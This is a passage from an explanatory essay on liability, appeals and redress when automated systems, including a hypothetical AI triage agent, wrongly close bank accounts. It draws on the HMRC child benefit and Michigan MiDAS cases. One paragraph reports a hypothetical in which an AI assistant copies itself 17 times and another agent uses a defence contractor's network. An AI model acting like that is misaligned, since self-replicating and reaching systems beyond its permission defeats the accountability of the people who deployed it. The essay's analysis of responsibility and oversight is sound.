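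Suppose the vendor trained its triage agent to predict which cases analysts would escalate, rather than whether a customer was innocent. If the agent also had no check for unread records, that would be evidence of poor care by the vendor, or by bank A if the bank had switched the check off. Asking how the agent was trained and checked is more informative than asking whether anyone foresaw the exact mistake about the shopkeeper, which nobody did. A court would still have to turn the map into percentages of liability, and reasonable judges could reach quite different figures from the same map.

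Rules about who pays can't be applied if nobody can tell whose agent made the mistake. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the agents has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company admits to owning the one that approved the plan.

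Arbel and colleagues distinguish two ways of identifying AI agents. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human or company that can be held responsible for it. "Thick" identity separates the agents themselves into lasting units with stable goals, so that the law can give each one its own incentives. To achieve both, they propose the A-corp, a new kind of company that people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property and be sued, and it would act only through a secure digital certificate. An A-corp that caused harm would risk losing the money and computing power that its agents need.

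Banks mostly need thin identity, and they are well placed to have it because they are licensed and know which vendors they pay. Thin identity would matter more if the triage agent started buying searches from agents outside the bank. The A-corp is harder to justify here. If the vendor's agent belonged to an A-corp with £1,000 in its account, the shopkeeper would face the same problem as with an insolvent vendor. The law would also need to require insurance or a minimum amount of capital.

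Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would instead hold whoever receives an output responsible for accepting it, because they are free to reject it. Under this "Downstream Principle", bank A would be responsible for using the summary, and bank B for using the marker. Burgess allows that evidence of negligence upstream could change how responsibility is divided.

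This principle gives the shopkeeper a simple answer, because the firms that turned her away are the ones she can find. It fits bank A well, since the bank had the payment references and could have checked them. It fits bank B less well, because only bank A held the evidence, although bank B could have asked her before refusing. The principle can't extend to the last person in the chain. Burgess gives end users the final responsibility for using the whole service, but the shopkeeper did not choose to use any of these agents.

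The four proposals would probably divide liability differently between the vendor and bank A. The division matters less to her if liability is joint and several, because she can then recover the full amount from any liable firm. A country could adopt that rule now, require the bank that acted against her to pay first, and let the firms argue in court over which proposal should set their shares.

### Strict liability and banks that refuse more customers

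All these routes are slow and uncertain ways to recover a loss of £10,000. A simpler rule would be strict liability, under which a bank pays for every closure or marker that turns out to be wrong, even if its staff were careful.

Strict liability would give banks a good reason to check properly. At the invented bank, having reviewers read the original payments in about 2,800 cases saved 799 innocent people's accounts. If the bank would otherwise have owed each of those people £10,000, it could spend up to about £2,850 per case and still break even. Most people would lose much less than a shopkeeper, but even at an average of £500, the bank could spend about £140 per case.

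The main danger is that the bank would find it cheaper to refuse the customers it is most likely to misjudge. In the earlier example, 0.3% of innocent customers with close family abroad lost their accounts in error, compared with 0.05% of other innocent customers. At £10,000 for each mistake, the expected cost is £30 for a customer with close family abroad and £5 for anyone else. A bank that makes £25 a year from an ordinary account would lose an average of £5 on each customer with close family abroad. It could avoid that loss by turning them all away, and the rule would then harm the people it was supposed to protect.

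A no-fault fund could avoid this by spreading the cost. Every bank would pay the same amount per customer, and the fund would compensate anyone who won an appeal. In the earlier example of the invented bank, 400 innocent people and 9 launderers got their accounts back. Paying each of them £10,000 would cost £4.09 million, or about £4 a year for each of the bank's million customers. The levy would be the same for a customer with relatives abroad as for anyone else, so the bank would save nothing by preferring one to the other. About 2% of the money would go to launderers, and innocent people who never appealed would get nothing.

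Under a flat levy, a careless bank pays no more than a careful one. Charging more to banks that make more mistakes would fix this, but it would again give banks a reason to refuse risky customers. A better formula might compare each bank with others that serve similar customers, and count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful closures, so that a bank could not improve its record by turning people away. This formula would need much better data than banks now keep.

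Britain already has something similar for fraud victims. Since October 2024, banks have had to repay most people who are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks usually split the cost equally, without anyone having to prove that either was careless. The system shows that banks can share losses by rule instead of arguing over each case. But it also gives receiving banks another reason to close accounts that might belong to scammers, and it offers nothing to innocent people whose accounts they close as a precaution.

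A modest scheme for those people could combine the two ideas. The bank that closed the account or filed the marker would pay first, up to a fixed limit, whenever an independent appeal found it wrong, and could then recover money from its vendor. A flat levy would cover the part of each payment that reflects the customer's higher risk, such as the extra £25 for customers with family abroad, so that higher-risk customers cost the bank no more to serve than anyone else. Suspicion reports would keep their protection.

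The appeal has to be independent, because a bank that owes £10,000 each time it admits a mistake will admit fewer of them. A right to a basic account would also help, since a bank can't avoid liability by refusing a customer it must accept. However, the EU's version of this right wouldn't cover the shop's account.

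## Finding everyone harmed by the same fault

Paying people who win an appeal doesn't help those who never appeal, and most of the people harmed probably never do. In 2023/24 Britain's ombudsman received about one complaint about a closed account for every 80 customers whom banks dropped over financial crime. Some customers will have settled the matter with their bank, but others presumably didn't know what the bank suspected or assumed complaining was pointless.

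### Why appeals miss most mistakes

The invented bank closes the accounts of 999 innocent people and 729 launderers. The earlier estimate of the cost of appeals assumed that half of the innocent people appealed. Suppose instead that only 5% of them appeal, along with 1% of the launderers, and that reviewers restore the accounts of 60% of the innocent people who appeal and none of the launderers.

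| | Innocent people | Launderers |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts closed | 999 | 729 |
| Appeals | 50 | 7 |
| Accounts restored | 30 | 0 |

The appeals process does nothing for 969 of the 999 innocent people (97%), although it looks generous because 30 of the 57 appeals (53%) succeed.

The 53% overturn rate is close to the true share of closures that were wrong, 58%, only by luck. If 1% of the innocent people and 5% of the launderers had appealed, the same reviewers would have restored 6 accounts out of 46, an overturn rate of 13%. The bank could then have advertised that its decisions were right 87% of the time, even though it had closed the same accounts.

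The bank's overturn rate is useful for spotting a sudden change, but it doesn't measure accuracy. A low rate can mean that the bank makes few mistakes, that innocent customers have given up, or that reviewers rarely change their minds. A high rate can mean that the bank is careless, or that only people with excellent evidence appeal.

### Reviewing closures at random

The bank can get a much better estimate by picking 300 of its 1,728 closures at random and examining each one again, whether or not the customer complained. If a share $p$ of all closures is wrong, the share in a random sample of $n$ cases will usually (19 times out of 20) fall within this distance of it:

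$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{300}} \approx 0.056$$

So the bank would know the wrongful share to within about 6 percentage points. A bank that closed 100 times as many accounts would need roughly the same sample size. The estimate would be less precise for smaller groups. If only 60 of the 300 customers had close family abroad, the margin of error for them would be about 13 points, so a bank that wants to check for discrimination should draw extra cases from that group.

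All this assumes that reviewers can tell who is innocent, which is a big assumption. Suppose they recognise 80% of the innocent people and wrongly clear 10% of the launderers. They would then report that 51% of closures were wrong instead of 58%. If the bank knew those two rates, it could correct the result:

$$\frac{0.505 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} \approx 0.58$$

It could estimate the rates by mixing in old cases where the truth later came out. But those cases are probably easier than average, so the correction would be rough.

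As in an appeal, reviewers need to see the original payments and have a chance to question the customer. Many former customers won't reply, and some cases will stay unclear. If reviewers find 150 people innocent and 90 guilty, and can't decide about the other 60, the bank should say that some cases are undecided and report that between 50% and 70% of the sampled closures were wrong. Even a range this wide would be an improvement, because banks currently publish no estimate.

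At eight hours per case, the review would take about 2,400 hours, a year's work for one or two people. It would also help some customers directly. The sample should include about 173 innocent people, and reviewers who recognised 80% of them would find 139, compared with the 30 who won appeals.

### Child benefit and the missing return flights

Two public bodies have had to re-examine thousands of decisions at once, and their results show what a review can find that appeals don't. One is HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, which pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. A parent who moves abroad usually loses the right to it, but HMRC had no reliable way of knowing when someone had left.

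The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to identify claimants who had left Britain. Airlines send passengers' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, before a flight. The Home Office compared these records with HMRC's list of claimants and gave HMRC the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC then suspended their payments and asked them to prove they lived in Britain.

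In a pilot in 2024, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that the person still had a job in Britain, which removed 527 of the 4,183 matches. When the full programme began in August 2025, those staff weren't available, and HMRC thought the check was too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. It moved the check to the end of the process, after the family had already lost the money. The travel data also went back five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only later.

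The airline records showed who had planned to fly, whether or not they flew. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who did not fly because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Their booking remained in the data, so they appeared to have emigrated. Other people flew out and came home by ferry or train, which the data didn't cover. Many families in Northern Ireland fly back to Dublin because it is cheaper and then cross the land border, so they had no return flight to Britain either.

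That pattern helped to expose the fault. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reported hundreds of cases in Northern Ireland, and a joint investigation with the Guardian then found more across the country. Calls to HMRC also rose, but according to the National Audit Office, complaints about child benefit did not. HMRC would have missed the problem if it had relied on complaints alone.

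At the end of October, HMRC stopped opening new cases and ran a simpler payroll check on all 23,794 families whose payments it had suspended. By mid-November it had automatically restored payments to 5,327 of them. It let others confirm by phone that they still lived in Britain.

| Position in April 2026 | Families | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the payroll check | 5,327 | 22% |
| Confirmed as eligible in another way | 8,829 | 37% |
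| Found ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Not yet settled | 628 | 3% |

At least 59% of the families kept their entitlement. The share who were eligible could be higher, because HMRC ended payments to people who didn't reply, and some of them may have been eligible parents who never saw the letter or couldn't face answering it. The letter sent to families travelling to most of Europe was 14 pages long and had more than 70 questions. The share could also be lower, because it is easier to bluff through a phone call than a request for documents.

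When auditors asked how claimants had been affected, HMRC pointed to how few complaints it had received and how little compensation it had paid. It had paid £3,200 to 51 people, or about one in every 280 families it had cleared. HMRC offered money only to those who could show a loss or distress, so the small total is weak evidence that the others weren't harmed.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

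The Michigan case was harsher, because the state accused people of deliberate fraud and then took their money. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* describes the sequence:

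1. MiDAS compared what employers said they had paid with what the claimant had reported, and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 or 14 days to answer.
3. If the claimant didn't answer in time, or chose certain options, the agency's rules required a finding of intentional fraud.
4. MiDAS sent a notice demanding the benefits back and, in addition, a penalty of two to four times the amount.
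5. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, it began to collect, first from tax refunds and then from wages.

Staff could carry out most of these steps, but they had to follow the same rules. The court remarked that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and the system shows that a chain can do a lot of harm without a language model.

Some of the flags were wrong because the system averaged a person's pay over a whole quarter, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, an earlier ruling in the same litigation. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income for the other eight. MiDAS would spread the money evenly, conclude that the person had earned $500 in each of those eight weeks, and flag the claim.

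Many people couldn't defend themselves because they didn't know about the accusation. The system examined claims up to six years old. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that it sent some questionnaires to online accounts people had stopped using and failed to send others at all. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, missed an online questionnaire about benefits she had last received almost a year earlier. Under the rules, her failure to respond counted as proof of intent, and the state demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She admitted that she had sometimes deleted the agency's emails, which is understandable for someone no longer claiming benefits.

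Claimants sued, and in a settlement the state agreed to stop collecting and to review the automated findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) estimated that the review would cover about 50,000 cases. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, had also pressed for a full review after early results were very bad.

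The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled, or about 44,000 in total. Appeals had settled only 4,955 cases from the same period, so even if every appellant had won, appeals would have corrected about a ninth as many findings as the review did.

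Human involvement apparently helped, though the investigators may have received a different mix of cases. Still, 44% is a very poor result for a stage that was meant to catch mistakes.

A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. A bank reviewing its account closures should make the same distinction, because a customer can break the rules by using a personal account for business without laundering money.

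The Michigan figures also show how a partial count can mislead. Only 8% of appeals had confirmed fraud, and Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported the resulting overturn rate as a "92% error rate". Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a first partial review found an error rate of 93%, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts, 20,965 wrong findings out of 22,427. The full review found that about 70% were wrong. A random sample of 22,427 cases would have been accurate to within a percentage point, so either the first batch was unrepresentative or the reviewers changed their standards. A random sample of 300 cases would have been more informative.

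### What carries over to banks

In both cases, the organisation already had, or could easily get, information that would have cleared many people. HMRC had payroll records, and bank A had the payment references. Both public bodies also treated a failure to reply as an answer, as banks do when they close the account of someone who stops replying to questions. In both cases, one fault harmed thousands of people who each thought the problem was theirs alone.

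The error rates themselves don't apply to banks. A payroll record is good evidence that someone lives in Britain, but no database shows that a person isn't a money launderer. A bank's review will therefore leave more cases undecided and depend more on what customers say.

Bank customers would also find it harder to discover each other than the families in Northern Ireland did. Those families knew that HMRC thought they had moved abroad, so a few conversations and a local journalist were enough to reveal what they had in common. The shopkeeper doesn't know what bank A thinks she did. Other families who pool money for their parents may have lost their accounts for the same reason, at her bank or at any other that bought the same triage agent, but none of them would recognise the pattern from a letter that doesn't explain the decision.

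Public bodies face pressure that banks mostly don't, from auditors, elected politicians and constitutional rights to a fair procedure. But banks have a regulator that can inspect them, and they keep detailed payment records, so searching for similar cases should be technically easier than it was in Michigan.

### How organisations resist

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes over AI systems, from wrongful arrests after facial recognition to cuts in home care. They sorted the challengers into four categories: affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers and professional bodies, and regulators. They also coded how the organisations responded and what resulted. None of the 43 disputes concerns a closed bank account, but it isn't hard to imagine each response at a bank.

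| Response | One of the study's examples | What a bank or vendor might say |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Workday argued that it only supplied hiring software and didn't make the decisions | The vendor says that the bank closed the account |
| Denying or playing down harm | Arkansas officials pointed out that some people had gained hours of home care, when nearly half had lost many | The fault affected a small number of customers |
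| Restricting who can complain, or where | Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to a New York company | Bank B says that she must complain to bank A |
| Defending the system | Britain's prime minister called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" shortly before the government dropped it | The software catches more launderers than people did |
| Keeping information secret | Idaho called its formula for disability budgets a trade secret | The bank can't discuss its reasons |
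| Conceding a little, or delaying | Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted a wider audit | The bank reopens one account and leaves the agent as it is |

Some of these answers can be true or legally necessary. The last row is probably the most relevant here, because settling with the person who complained is cheap and ends the dispute, but does nothing for everyone else with the same problem.

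In the study's case table, organisations abandoned the disputed system in 16 of the 43 cases, but affected people got compensation or had their position restored in only seven. The gap is partly because some disputes were about preventing harm, so there was nobody to compensate yet. Still, an organisation can stop using a bad system and consider the matter closed without repairing the harm it caused.

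Winning may not be enough either. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace its formula, after a lawsuit that began in 2012. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt over the delays, and the work was still unfinished in 2026. By contrast, four disputes ended within the year they began. In each, the harm was immediate, it was obvious who had caused it, and the organisation had an easy alternative. The shopkeeper's case meets the first and third conditions, since she lost her account and the agent could read one more field, but it doesn't meet the second because she has no way to see the cause.

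Pi and colleagues chose disputes that had become public, so their figures can't show how often challenges succeed in general. Figures on appeals have the same problem, because challenges that fail quietly rarely reach a newspaper or a court.

### Reopening cases without an appeal

A bank shouldn't wait for each customer to work out that something went wrong. Any of these events should make it look for similar cases:

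- An appeal succeeds because of something a system did, such as failing to read a field, rather than because of facts peculiar to that customer.
- A random review finds the same mistake more than once.
- Calls, complaints or successful appeals rise sharply after a change to a model, a rule or a source of data.
- The bank or its vendor repairs a fault that could have affected past decisions.
- Another firm withdraws a marker or reports a fault in a product that the bank also uses.

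HMRC's figures suggest how much harm the third of these could have prevented. The calls it handled in a week briefly reached 10% of its open cases in August 2025, when fewer than 900 cases were open. The figure was 4% in the week beginning 15 September and 13% two weeks later, when more than 14,000 of the suspensions were still to come. Calls can rise for innocent reasons, so an alarm like this shouldn't shut a programme down by itself. But a quick check of 50 random cases in August would probably have revealed the problem before most of the families lost any money.

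For the shopkeeper, the first event is enough. Once bank A accepts that the triage agent missed her payment references, it can list every closure that followed a summary with the same gap. Suppose the invented bank has the same fault and finds 300 such closures, 200 of which affected innocent customers. At the rates above, appeals would restore about six of those accounts. If the bank instead wrote to all 300 customers and half of the innocent ones sent proof of who had paid them, it would restore 100.

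The bank shouldn't restore all 300 accounts automatically, because a launderer could also type "Mum and Dad". HMRC could safely reinstate people by computer because payroll records come from the employer, not the claimant. The bank could do the same where it has equally independent evidence, and otherwise ask the customer a short question and check the answer. If the customer doesn't reply, the case should stay unresolved. The bank should also suspend the fraud marker while it checks, because many of these people will have found another bank or still be looking for one, and they need a clean record more than they need their old account.

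HMRC began its second attempt more carefully in March 2026. It restored the payroll check at the beginning, added ferry and rail journeys, and gave families at least a month to reply before stopping any money. It opened only 50 cases a week at first, and a separate team checked every one.

### Group claims and regulators

A bank has an obvious reason not to look for more people it may have to compensate, so someone outside the bank must be able to force it to look. Two kinds of lawsuit tried in Michigan differed greatly in reach.

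One lawsuit sought damages for everyone whose money the state had wrongly seized. It took nearly nine years, according to Bridge Michigan (2024), and ended in a $20 million settlement that the court found fair and adequate (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that each person who was paid got back more than the state had taken, and 969 also received hardship awards for things like bankruptcies and evictions.

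The state first estimated that around 40,000 people were affected. The Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to those who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, which left 8,205. Of those, 3,206 filed a claim. One woman told the judge that her claim had been refused. An earlier ruling had found that she left her job voluntarily, which she denied, and the judge said he had no power to change that ruling.

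The other lawsuit made the state review its findings. The review covered 62,784 cases, and nobody had to fill in a form. As a result, the state was refunding more than $20.8 million by August 2017, over six years before the damages settlement. If a bank's software is faulty, an order to search and correct the bank's records would therefore probably help more people than a fund they have to apply to. Damages are still needed for what a correction can't repair, such as a lost business.

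British courts make group claims for data protection damages difficult. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court blocked one against Google on behalf of more than four million iPhone users, because each user would have had to prove their own damage. Families harmed by the same fault in the triage agent could face this obstacle too, because their losses range from an afternoon to a shop.

More promisingly, the FCA can order firms to examine past cases and pay redress, without waiting for complaints, where many customers may have lost money because the firms broke its rules. However, it can generally do this only for losses that a court could also have remedied. If the shopkeeper has no legal claim because bank A gave proper notice, the FCA may not be able to order compensation for people like her. It could still require banks to carry out random reviews and publish the results. It could also compare banks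 that use the same vendor, which no customer or single bank can do.

The bank shouldn't judge the disputed cases itself. In September 2026 the Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs, examined British government schemes that compensate people harmed by public bodies. Its report, *System failure in govt compensation schemes* (2026), says that 76% of survey respondents found the claim process distressing or retraumatising. People with bad experiences were probably more likely to respond, but the committee's main objection, that claimants have to trust the body that harmed them, doesn't depend on the percentage. The committee wants an independent body to design and run the schemes. For banks, the regulator could choose the random sample and the ombudsman could decide the cases that remain in dispute, while the bank pays for the work and searches its own records.
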